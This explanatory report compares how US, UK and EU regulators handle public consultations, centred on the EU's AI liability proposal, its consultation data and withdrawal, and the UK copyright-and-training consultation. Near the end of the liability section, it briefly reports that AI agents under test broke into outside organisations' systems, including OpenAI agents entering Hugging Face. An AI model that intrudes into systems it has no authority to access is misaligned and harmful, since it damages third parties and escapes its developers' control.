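# What AI regulators should do when developers and affected publics systematically disagree

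## What is a public consultation, and what must a regulator do with the answers?

When a government asks who should pay if an AI system injures someone, the companies that build such systems and the people exposed to them often give opposite answers. Officials then have to write one rule that applies to both.

Regulators usually gather views through a public consultation, a formal invitation to comment on a proposed rule or policy before the government settles it. Anyone may reply, and respondents include developers (the companies and organisations that build AI models or systems), trade associations, universities, campaign groups and members of the affected public. The affected public are people who bear the effects of AI without controlling it, such as consumers, patients and artists whose pictures went into training data. Each reply counts as one submission. "Regulator" here means any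 public body that writes or applies the rules, such as an agency, a ministry or the European Commission, the EU's executive.

In a consultation, a regulator normally asks questions, receives submissions, analyses them, publishes a response and makes a decision. How it asks the questions strongly affects who can answer them. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted on AI models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. It asked 9 questions with 52 sub-questions. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), a comparison of three governments' AI consultations, found that most respondents answered only a few of them.

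People then send in submissions by web form, letter or email, over a period of between a week and three months. Officials sort the submissions by question and type of respondent, pull out the arguments and evidence, and try to spot template letters and fakes. In the published response, the regulator sets out the arguments and its view of them. The result may be a binding rule, a bill, a policy paper or nothing. A regulator can leave out the published response unless the law requires one, which depends on the country and the kind of body running the consultation.

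An agency that applies a statute has the least freedom to act on the answers. The legislature has already set the goal, and often the factors that count, so the agency cannot grant a request that falls outside the statute, however many people support it. A ministry forming policy can choose any option, combine several or drop the idea, but it needs parliament's agreement if the policy requires a law. The European Commission has in principle the exclusive right to propose EU legislation and chooses a proposal's subject, aim and content, but the European Parliament and the Council of member states then amend and adopt the text. A Commission consultation therefore shapes the draft that they start negotiating from. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), from the office that investigates complaints about EU institutions,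 describes the Commission's discretion as broad because its proposals involve political, economic and social choices. The Commission must still be able to show that it considered all relevant factors and evidence.

### United States

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the procedure that US lawyers call notice and comment. The agency publishes its proposed rule, lets interested people send in written data, views or arguments, and must consider them before issuing the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The Act does not explicitly require the agency to reply to comments.

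The courts themselves created the duty to respond to comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when agencies began to make a great deal of policy by rule and judges began to treat silence on a serious objection as a sign of arbitrary decision-making. The standard wording now comes from the US Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), which says that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments" received during the comment period. That sentence was an aside in a case about whether an agency needs notice and comment to change its interpretation of its own regulation, and the Court decided that it does not. Lower courts have nonetheless relied on the aside without hesitation, and Levin doubts that the present justices would retreat from it.

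The duty to respond then depends on what counts as "significant". Courts commonly treat a comment as significant only if it is relevant and accepting its point would require the agency to change the rule. An agency need not answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. Judges disagree about borderline cases. Two federal appeals courts considered the same comment, from a New York land conservancy, on the same tax regulation. One held that the Treasury had answered it too curtly, the other that the comment was too vague to need an answer. Under the usual test, the number of people who make a point does not matter.

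The US Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows that failing to answer one argument can put a regulator's whole plan at risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a single federal plan for 23 states whose ozone-forming pollution drifts into their neighbours' air. It chose the pollution controls by finding the level of spending beyond which more money would improve downwind air very little, and it assumed in this calculation that all 23 states would take part. Commenters warned that the result might change if some states dropped out. The EPA added a clause keeping the plan in force in whichever states remained, but did not explain why the same controls would still be cost-effective there. Litigation then removed 12 of the 23 states, which had accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions that the plan addressed.

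The Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the states and companies that had asked it to, because the EPA had offered "no reasoned response" to the commenters' concern. The emergency order rested on a prediction of who would win and applied the Clean Air Act's own standard of review. Levin thinks the reasoning carries over readily to the Administrative Procedure Act, though he is less happy about the result. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, argued that only one comment in a voluminous file had raised the objection, ambiguously at best, and that the supposed error had probably not affected the EPA's decision. If she was right, a well-funded opponent can overwhelm an agency with comments and later search them for a point the agency failed to answer. Administrative lawyers call the wider problem "ossification", meaning that agencies regulate more slowly because they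 must defend themselves against every plausible objection.

Agencies also often reply to a comment without changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies did this to build a record that would stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

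None of these requirements applies when an agency only requests information. The *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* explains that an agency must use notice and comment for regulations with the force of law, but can publish an interpretation without it. A request for information proposes no rule, so the agency has no final rule to give reasons for, and a court ordinarily has nothing to strike down. The US government has often asked about AI this way. The 40 federal AI dockets that Tran and colleagues collected from ten agencies include both proposed regulations and requests for information, and the official responses include guidance documents, white papers and reports. The NTIA's questions about downloadable models led to a report to the White House, and the people who answered them had no right under the Act to a reply.

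### United Kingdom

UK law contains no general duty to consult. A duty can come from a statute, from a promise or from a settled practice, and a public body that chooses to consult without any such duty must still do it fairly. What fairness requires goes back to a dispute over school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), in which the judge adopted four principles that the parents' barrister, Stephen Sedley, had put to him:

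1. The public body consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
3. It allows adequate time for them to do so.
4. It conscientiously takes the responses into account when it decides.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these Gunning principles in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). Central government had cut funding for council tax relief, a discount for poor households, and the London borough of Haringey consulted residents on a scheme that would pass the shortfall on to recipients. The consultation papers implied that there was no alternative. The council could have raised council tax, cut services or drawn on its reserves, but it had already rejected those options without telling residents. The Court held the consultation unlawful. Lord Reed, one of the judges, stressed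 that the general public could not be expected to know the subject, so people needed an outline of the realistic alternatives and the main reasons for the council's choice before they could take part meaningfully.

That reasoning ought to worry a ministry that consults on something as technical as AI and presents only its preferred scheme. But the Court only declared that Haringey had acted unlawfully and did not make it consult again. The word "conscientiously" describes how the council must consider the responses, so a council that has weighed them honestly may still adopt the scheme that most of them opposed.

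The American rule is stricter than the British one about written replies but looser about timing. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), which Levin discusses, federal agencies had put an interim rule into force, taken comments afterwards, and then finalised the rule unchanged. A lower court had faulted them for not keeping an open mind. The US Supreme Court found no requirement of open-mindedness in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act and let the rule stand. A British court applying the first Gunning principle would have found that sequence hard to accept.

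### European Union

Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union obliges the Commission to "carry out broad consultations with parties concerned", so that the Union's actions are coherent and transparent. The Commission sets out the details in its 2021 Better Regulation Guidelines and an accompanying toolbox. *By Invitation Only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the campaign group Transparency International EU, quotes the basic rule that the Commission should consult broadly and transparently, "seeking a whole spectrum of views", so that particular constituencies do not skew its conclusions. A proposal with significant effects needs an impact assessment, which is a study of the options and their likely consequences. Each impact assessment comes with an online public consultation of at least twelve weeks.

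The guidelines also allow exceptions for good reasons, including "political urgency", which they do not define. The Commission maintains that the guidelines are not binding law. The European Ombudsman replied, drawing on EU case law, that an institution limits its own discretion by publishing rules for itself and must give reasons when it departs from them.

That argument arose over the omnibuses, simplification packages that the Commission has been using to amend many laws at once and cut companies' costs. The first, Omnibus I, was published on 26 February 2025. It proposed amending two sustainability directives, one on what companies must report and the other on how they must check for environmental and human rights harm. The Commission had made no impact assessment, citing urgency, and had held no full public consultation. It pointed instead to a 2023 call for evidence, events in 2024,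 unsolicited letters, and a two-day "reality check" and a political workshop with selected stakeholders in February 2025.

The European Ombudsman inspected the files and found that most of the February invitees had been industry representatives. The Commission could not explain how it had picked them or ensured balance. The earlier exercises had dealt with simplification and reporting in general, so some groups may not have known that these particular laws were at stake. The Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. On a farm policy proposal in the same inquiry, the Commission had consulted only the four main farming organisations because it wanted those "directly concerned", although the proposal might also affect the environment. On 25 November 2025 the Ombudsman concluded that the procedural failings in these two files and a third, on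 migrant smuggling, together amounted to maladministration. She left the merits of the proposals to the legislators, and her recommendations do not bind the Commission.

The Commission answered in February 2026 and followed up in April with a policy paper. It promised to record its exceptions and explain them in public. It also listed what could make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action", and named the call for evidence as its main way of hearing from people under the faster procedure. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the cases on 23 June, welcomes the promises but finds much of the detail unconvincing. The Ombudsman considered "political context" too vague. She also wanted people to be able to comment on the preferred option once officials had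 worked it out, because a call for evidence comes at the very start, when the Commission has revealed little about the options it has in mind. Consultation can therefore come too early, when people have very little to respond to, as well as too late, when the regulator has already made up its mind.

In October 2026, Kergueno and colleagues were harsher about the revision of the guidelines then under way. They read it as letting a single commissioner decide on exemptions from consultation and as setting no transparency or balance requirements for targeted consultations such as reality checks. They were campaigning against Omnibus I's results as well as its procedure, but their complaint about how invitees were selected matches what the Ombudsman found in the files.

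The Ombudsman's three cases concerned sustainability, migration and farming, but AI rules have since gone through an omnibus too. On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented a digital package that proposed streamlining the rules on AI, cybersecurity and data. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus*, written when talks on the AI part were in their final stage, judged that it was already too late to assess that part properly. It suggested that parliamentary committees could still request an impact assessment of the most relevant amendments to the rest of the package.

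### Reasons instead of votes

A regulator in any of these systems may lawfully side with a minority of submissions, or even a single one, as long as it has consulted properly, stays within its legal mandate and can give its reasons. In the United States, an agency takes a greater legal risk by ignoring one person's good argument than by rejecting a weak argument made by ten thousand people. There is a decent case for this approach, because respondents choose themselves and a head count therefore largely measures who heard about the consultation and had the time or organisation to answer.

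The arrangement favours people who can write submissions that an agency dare not ignore. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Such comments cost money to produce. Levin reports the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg's conclusion that notice and comment improves decisions and lends them legitimacy but cannot give citizens an equal voice, partly because officials attend most closely to industry and other practised participants. The procedural duties let the regulator decide how much weight to give each side's argument, so they cannot settle a dispute in which developers and the affected public argue competently for opposite outcomes.

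A consultation gives the public little power. "Consult" is the second-lowest of five levels on a scale of participation from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body of practitioners. At the lowest level, "inform", the government gives people balanced information. At "consult", it gets their feedback on its analysis, alternatives or decisions. At "involve", it works with them throughout the process so that it consistently understands and considers their concerns. At "collaborate", they are partners in every part of the decision, including developing alternatives and choosing the preferred one. At "empower", the government carries out what the public decides. Each level comes with a promise to the public, and the promise at "consult" includes telling people how their input influenced the decision.

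An ordinary consultation on AI rules is at the second of these five levels. Higher levels are not automatically better, and regulators often can't use all of them, because an agency that applies a statute usually has no power to let the public make the final decision.

### Three consultations on AI

Aaronson and Moreno used the IAP2 scale to compare how Australia, the United States and Colombia consulted on AI in 2023 and 2024. They listed everyone whose submission was public, grouped them by how they described themselves, and looked for evidence that each government had used the submissions.

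| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | NTIA | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation |
| Subject | Discussion paper on responsible AI | AI models with downloadable weights | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
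| Submissions | 510 (447 public) | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Firms or private sector | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Universities and research bodies | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profits or civil society | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| What followed | Interim response, January 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

That is roughly one submission for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians and one million Americans. Aaronson and Moreno emphasise that less than one percent of each population took part, but one percent is an odd benchmark, since in the United States it would mean more than three million submissions. Their account of how the governments publicised the consultations is more informative. Colombia's ministry published the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not include it in the call for comments, and one respondent complained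 that it was hard to find. The NTIA announced its request in Washington speeches and the government's official journal, and there is little sign that it sought out people who did not already follow such announcements. Australia did more, holding eleven roundtables and a virtual town hall that drew 345 people. During the consultation, a public inquiry also reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts, which may have made Australians more willing to respond.

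Governments' feedback to participants varied just as much. Australia's interim response summarised the submissions and tied some of their concerns to measures. For example, it linked calls for specialised oversight to a temporary expert group that would advise on AI guardrails. In the United States, the head of the NTIA said in a speech on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, that the agency had "listened to concerns", but did not say which. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency's later report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia's ministry issued its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed and said that citizens' contributions had improved it. The roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark what had changed.

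Aaronson and Moreno added two levels to the IAP2 scale, "acknowledging" and "responsive". They credit Australia, Colombia and the United States with informing, consulting and acknowledging, but none of them with being responsive. The verdict on Australia is debatable, because they describe how the feedback influenced the creation of the expert group, and a reader could fairly call that a response, though a small and temporary one. They may be too generous to the United States and Colombia. Under IAP2, a government that consults promises to report how the input influenced the decision, and by their account neither government did so.

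The study has other weaknesses. It covers three countries, chosen partly because their governments publish the comments they receive, which probably makes them more open than most. The three exercises also differed in kind. A broad discussion paper, a specialised technical question and a nearly finished roadmap would attract different respondents even with identical publicity. Australia released no details of who attended its live events, so the table counts only the people who wrote in. Colombia's form collected personal details and made it hard to tell whether someone was answering for an organisation, so the single "individual" recorded there is weak evidence of how many people spoke only for themselves. The most serious weakness is that Aaronson and Moreno did not systematically compare the requests in the submissions with the final documents. Their charge that policymakers are not listening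 rests largely on missing records, and officials in Washington or Bogotá may have changed a draft because of a comment without recording it.

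## How far apart are businesses and the public on liability for AI harm?

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm involving AI, breaks down the consultation answers by group and explains why the Commission kept or dropped each measure. Readers can therefore compare what respondents asked for with what the Commission did.

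The European Parliament asked for such a law in October 2020. The Commission consulted on it for twelve weeks from October 2021, proposed it in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The dispute was mostly about the burden of proof, meaning who has to prove a disputed fact. In a damages claim, that is usually the injured person.

### A robot hits a pushchair

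The Commission illustrated the problem with an invented accident. A company cleans a city's streets with autonomous robots that an employee supervises remotely. A robot fails to recognise a colourful pushchair parked in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner and drives into it. The collision injures the baby and damages the pushchair, and the father suffers psychological trauma from seeing it happen.

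Under national fault rules, the family must prove the harm, a wrongful act or omission by an identifiable person, and a causal link between the two. The harm is clear, but the family cannot tell from the accident scene what caused it. The vision software may have misread its surroundings, its supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install one. The supervisor may have missed a warning, or someone may have deliberately interfered with the sensors.

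Even if they establish that the supervisor was not watching, they must still show that this led to the collision. An expert with access to the robot's logs might rule out some causes, but the Commission thought it would probably be impossible to trace the crash to a specific input, because several opaque systems had interacted.

The family could also sue the robot's producer under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which was then in force. They would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the producer was at fault. However, the directive did not cover the makers of the software, defects introduced by a later update, or the father's trauma, and the family could not use it against the cleaning company. The Commission therefore proposed a revised Product Liability Directive for claims against producers, together with an AI Liability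 Directive for claims based on anyone's fault.

In 2022 it had no court cases to cite, since most of the systems it was worried about were not yet on the market. It also left out situations where a person acts on an AI system's advice, such as a doctor who accepts a suggested diagnosis. In that situation, the patient's family can examine the doctor's decision in the ordinary way.

### What each option would change

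The mildest option was to require disclosure of evidence. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was still a proposal in 2022. It would require providers and professional users of "high-risk" systems to keep records, but would not give injured people a right to see them. Under a disclosure rule, the family could ask for the robot's logs and instructions, and a court could order their release while protecting trade secrets.

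If a company refused to hand over the logs, the Commission proposed a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true unless the other side disproves it. For example, if the family wanted the logs to prove that the robot's sensors were dirty and the company withheld them, the court would presume that the sensors were dirty. The company could still produce evidence that they were clean, or that dirt had nothing to do with the accident.

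A separate presumption would deal with causation. If the family showed that the company had broken an AI Act requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, for instance by running the robot in poor light against its instructions, the court would presume that the breach caused the collision. The company could rebut the presumption by proving that a passer-by had pushed the robot. The Commission acknowledged that this would not always be enough, because the necessary record might not exist and the presumption would not apply to systems outside the high-risk category, which the Commission thought would include autonomous drones.

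It therefore added a more general form of relief that would apply to any AI system. The family would have to prove what the company did wrong and show that this plausibly led to the harmful output, but they would not have to explain how the software produced that output from the company's fault.

Under all of these measures, the family still has to identify someone's mistake. A reversed burden of proof, which the Parliament had requested, would make the cleaning company liable unless it proved it was not at fault. If nobody could establish what had happened inside the robot, the company would lose, whereas under the existing rules the family would. An irrebuttable presumption would go further and bar the company from disproving the presumed fact.

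Under strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, the family would only have to show that the robot had hit the pushchair, so even a careful company would have to pay. Almost all EU countries already treat cars this way. The Commission considered strict liability only for professional operators of listed technologies that could seriously harm bystanders, such as autonomous vehicles. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the family got its money even if the operator went bankrupt. The insurer could then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker of defective software.

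### The answers by group

The AI part of the consultation drew 233 responses. They included 95 from individual citizens, 63 from business associations, 29 from companies, 14 from research institutions, 10 from non-governmental organisations, 7 from consumer organisations and 5 from national ministries. The Commission identified no organised campaigns. Not everyone answered every question, so the totals vary by question.

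| Measure | Citizens for | Consumer, academic and non-governmental bodies for | Businesses for | Businesses against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evidence | 80 of 92 (87%) | 30 of 32 (94%) | 28 of 86 (33%) | 27 of 86 (31%) |
| Presumption after a refusal to disclose | 77 of 92 (84%) | 21 of 31 (68%) | 19 of 86 (22%) | 54 of 86 (63%) |
| Presumption that a provider's breach caused the harm | 82 of 91 (90%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | 26 of 86 (30%) | 36 of 86 (42%) |
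| Presumption that a user's breach caused the harm | 54 of 92 (59%) | 20 of 31 (65%) | 30 of 86 (35%) | 25 of 86 (29%) |
| Easing or shifting the burden of proof on how an AI system works | 81 of 92 (88%) | 29 of 32 (91%) | 21 of 86 (24%) | 54 of 86 (63%) |

On four of the five measures, support was between 54 and 64 percentage points higher among citizens than among businesses. Businesses were almost evenly divided on disclosure, however, with more than a third taking no side. Their opposition doubled when refusing to disclose had consequences in court. This matters because a duty to hand over evidence has little effect if companies can ignore it without penalty.

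The gap was smallest on presumptions against professional users of AI, at 24 points. Companies that sell AI had an obvious reason to prefer these presumptions, which put the risk on their customers, but the published figures do not separate sellers from users. The Commission gives the business figures shown in the table in two passages but reverses them in a third, with 30 against and 25 in favour. The table is probably right, because the Commission cited business answers as support for covering users as well as producers.

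A more important contradiction concerns the basic problem of whether people harmed by AI may be less protected than others. In its main text, the Commission reported that even a majority of business respondents agreed that they may be, but its own figures rule this out. An annex gives 45 businesses agreeing and 22 disagreeing in one place, and the reverse in another. Across all groups, 139 respondents agreed, and 106 of them were citizens, consumer organisations, ministries, non-governmental organisations or research institutions. That leaves 33 others, so 45 businesses cannot have agreed. The version with 22 agreeing and 45 disagreeing fits the totals.

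Businesses and the public agreed on some points. Of 85 businesses, 35 accepted that opaque and complex AI could make a claim hard to prove, and 24 did not. Only 32 percent of businesses gave "no EU action" as their first choice, compared with 14 percent of all respondents.

### Strict liability and the smaller firms

The consultation offered two versions of strict liability. Under minimum harmonisation, EU countries could keep or adopt rules more generous to injured people than the EU rule. Full harmonisation would not allow this. Respondents could support both versions.

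More citizens supported full harmonisation (68 of 88) than minimum harmonisation (47 of 88). Among 84 businesses, 12 supported minimum harmonisation and 59 opposed it, while 28 supported full harmonisation and 35 opposed it. Much of the business opposition therefore seems to have come from concern about facing stricter rules in some countries than in others. Businesses that supported strict liability in their written responses usually wanted it confined to a few high-risk cases, with clear exceptions or limits on what people could claim for.

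The Commission's document is inconsistent about the consumer organisations' position. According to the main text, all seven supported minimum harmonisation, but in the more detailed annex four were in favour and three against. The annex also lists six as opposed to full harmonisation, which would set a European ceiling, and none in favour. They were much less united about the limited regime on offer. In a 2020 webinar, one European consumer organisation had argued that people need effective redress whatever the level of risk, which may explain some of the reluctance to support a scheme covering only selected technologies.

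Small firms differed from businesses overall. The nine that responded individually supported the burden-of-proof measures, and almost all of them supported strict liability. Associations representing mainly small and medium-sized firms split roughly evenly on most questions. Smaller firms also differed in an earlier Commission consultation, in 2020, when 60 percent of them wanted national liability rules adapted to AI, compared with 45 percent of companies overall.

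A small firm can be the injured party, such as when a robot wrecks a shop's stock. The old product liability rules excluded property intended for professional use, so the shop would depend on a fault claim. Small firms are also less able to pay lawyers to study 27 sets of national rules. Nine firms are very few, though. Some representatives of smaller businesses feared high insurance premiums, and a start-up organisation warned in 2020 that strict liability for high-risk AI could stifle innovation. The 63 percent figure for "business" opposition combines all these views, and associations made up about two-thirds of the business respondents.

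Most written objections from businesses were about principle or timing. Companies and associations argued that AI is no more dangerous than other technologies, that dangerous uses were still hypothetical and that national courts could already ease the burden of proof. Some feared that disclosure would cost them control of their intellectual property. These are reasonable points, and confidentiality orders can address the concern about intellectual property. On the other side, some respondents doubted that disclosure would achieve much, since an injured person could not understand the technical records. If they were right, disclosure, the measure businesses minded least, would also be the least helpful to injured people.

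### How the Commission weighed the two sides

In its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission kept disclosure and the rebuttable presumptions, rejected a reversed burden of proof and postponed strict liability. It explained that reversing the burden would expose companies to higher liability risks and might hamper innovation.

The impact assessment gives several reasons for not reversing the burden of proof. National laws start from the principle that the injured person proves the claim, and a rebuttable presumption keeps that principle. A reversal would interfere more with national law and might not be politically feasible. It would also put people harmed by AI in a better position than people harmed by anything else, although the stated aim was equal protection. Finally, 54 of 86 businesses (63 percent) opposed shifting the burden, and the Commission cited this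 as one reason for dropping the idea. Yet on the same page as the results by group, it also wrote that liable parties' interest in preserving compensation gaps "should not define public policy".

The two statements are compatible if the Commission set the goal of equal protection without regard to what businesses wanted, then listened to them when choosing how to reach it. That would be sensible, because companies' knowledge of what a rule would cost is useful evidence about how to write it, but their wish to avoid paying for harm they have caused is a poor reason to leave people uncompensated.

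The other results only partly support this explanation. Businesses opposed the presumption after a refusal to disclose as often as they opposed shifting the burden (54 of 86, or 63 percent, in each case), and fewer of them supported the presumption. The Commission kept it anyway. Since that level of opposition was not enough to defeat a measure, the other reasons must have led the Commission to reject the reversed burden, and the percentage added little to its argument.

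The percentage also comes from a question that the Commission appears to have described differently for each group. According to the annex, the consultation asked whether the burden of proof should shift to the defendant where a claim depends on how a complex or opaque system operates. This is much narrower than the Parliament's proposal, under which the operator would have to disprove fault in general. The Commission reported that citizens and civil society supported "an alleviation of the burden of proof" about the system's functioning, but that businesses opposed "shifting the burden of proof". The annex lists only one question that fits both descriptions, and the totals are consistent with a single question. The Commission therefore seems to have counted the public's yes as support for the weaker measure it had chosen, and the businesses' no as opposition to the stronger one it had rejected.

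A shift in the burden of proof limited to opaque AI systems deserved its own assessment. The argument that reversing the burden would favour people harmed by AI is convincing for simple, transparent systems, where they can prove their case like anyone else. It is weaker for opaque systems, where a shift might only restore equality with other claimants. The Commission reasonably worried that people would have to prove a system was opaque before they could benefit from the rule, but courts could have presumed opacity until the company showed otherwise.

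The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave this one a positive opinion with reservations. It asked why the options did not include the Parliament's complete reversal. The Commission then expanded its reasons, taking "stakeholder feedback" into account. Officials may therefore have used the business percentage partly to defend a choice they had already made.

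### Why strict liability had to wait

The Commission had better grounds for postponing strict liability. It would have needed to list the technologies covered before most were on sale, and insurers said they lacked accident data. It was also unclear whether the milder measures would leave a gap in compensation. The Commission promised to review accidents, insurance and any remaining gaps, and then reconsider strict liability.

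It also cited the opposition of "a clear majority" of businesses. A clear majority did oppose minimum harmonisation, the version it was referring to, but only 42 percent opposed full harmonisation. It presented the review as a response to the citizens and organisations that wanted strict liability. The Scrutiny Board was sceptical. It observed that the staged option looked identical in substance to burden-of-proof measures alone, since any law can be reviewed later, and insisted that the two receive equal scores.

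These two options each received a final score of 24 points, and strict liability received 21. All three got the same mark for preventing a lack of compensation, although the Commission itself wrote that strict liability could do this "even more effectively". One extra point for strict liability would not have changed the ranking, but the equal marks suggest that the scoring reflected its drawbacks more accurately than its main benefit.

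Cost was also a weak argument for waiting. The Commission estimated that its preferred option would add €5.35–16.1 million a year to liability insurance premiums across the EU, which totalled more than €42 billion. Adding limited strict liability raised the estimate to €8.89–26.82 million, and adding compulsory insurance raised it to €12.44–37.57 million. An injured person would save about €2,000 per case on proving their claim under the preferred option and €2,500 under strict liability.

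These numbers are uncertain because the supporting economic study modelled packages that included strict liability and did not examine the burden-of-proof measures alone. The Board told the Commission to be more open about this and to justify its claim that businesses would gain more from legal certainty than they would lose, a claim that contradicted what businesses had said. Still, if the Commission believed its own estimates, it had little reason to treat cost as an obstacle.

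### The withdrawal

The Commission had chosen the least intrusive tools partly because it thought governments would accept them, but they did not. Defending the withdrawal before the Parliament on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" of member states and said that no agreement had been in sight. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which already cover some aspects of liability. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

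Deadlock is a legitimate reason to drop a bill, and the same governments would probably not have accepted a tougher one. The claim that other laws fill the gap is harder to accept, because the Commission itself wrote in 2022 that the AI Act was not designed to help individuals obtain compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, also objects that fines punish a company without paying the person it harmed, and that fault and causation remain difficult to prove.

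The withdrawal also ended the promised review of strict liability. People who wanted strict liability in 2022 had been promised this review, but only in a bill that never passed.

Socialist and Green members of the Parliament now want the rules back. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, who wants AI companies to face the same liability as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. But as Stanciuc notes, parts of the Act are not yet in force, and a simplification package delayed a core part of it. Kokalari led the Parliament's work on that package. The disagreement does not completely follow party lines, since Axel Voss, a German conservative, included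 liability requirements in a proposal for an international inspection regime, according to Soares.

The Commission offered no successor proposal in that debate.

### What applies from 9 December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024, and EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Commission's web page *Liability for defective products*, EU product liability rules have aimed since 1985 for a fair balance between the interests of consumers and producers.

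Software, including AI, now counts as a product. In the pushchair case, the family could sue the robot's manufacturer or the maker of its AI software without proving fault. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software maker's guide to the change, explains that a manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The father could claim for his trauma if it is a medically recognised condition. For claims against producers, the law now gives injured people much of what the public side asked for in the consultation.

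The family's position against the cleaning company has not improved. If the robot had no defect and the supervisor was not watching, they must rely on national fault rules and whatever help a national court chooses to give. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment system is in the same position, because the directive does not compensate discrimination as such.

It does not cover purely financial losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade press article, points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. As such agents spread, this exclusion may matter to more people than harm from out-of-control robots does.

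A directive also needs national legislation before an injured person can rely on it against a private company. Austria was late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found that the government had not sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for liability rules to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on AI governance, told Jahangir that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large developers' experiments cause harm. Product liability law offers little protection in such cases because it covers products that a company has put on the market and compensates only natural persons. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing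 and development. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

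## How have governments weighed creators against AI developers over training data?

Writers, musicians and photographers say that AI developers have used their work without permission. Developers train generative AI models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright, and the models' output can then compete with the creators of those works.

Creators belong to the affected public, but they are also an organised economic interest. Trade associations represent them, large publishers and record labels hold many of the rights, and a rule requiring licences would bring some creators money. Developers, for their part, want cheap data. These financial interests do not make either side's arguments wrong, but they mean a government cannot treat creators as a disinterested public.

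The UK government consulted on the use of copyrighted works to train AI from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Under UK law, a company that copies protected works in the country to train a commercial model usually needs a licence from the rights holder, often for a fee. A 2014 exception allows data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. Berry and Huang write in an article for the law firm Linklaters that an attempt to broker an industry code of practice on training had failed before the consultation.

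### Four options

The government wanted rights holders to control their work and earn money from it, developers to have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material, and everyone to know more about what went into the models. It put forward four options, including doing nothing.

| Option | What it would mean | Support among online respondents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Developers training in the UK still need a licence unless a narrow existing exception applies | 7% |
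| Licences in all cases | The same basic rule, with transparency duties and possibly new rules for models trained abroad | 88% |
| Broad exception | Developers may copy any work they can lawfully access, and rights holders cannot opt out | 0.5% |
| Exception with an opt-out | Developers may copy such works unless the rights holder has objected in a form that machines can read, and must be open about what they used | 3% |

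The remaining 1.5% gave no preference.

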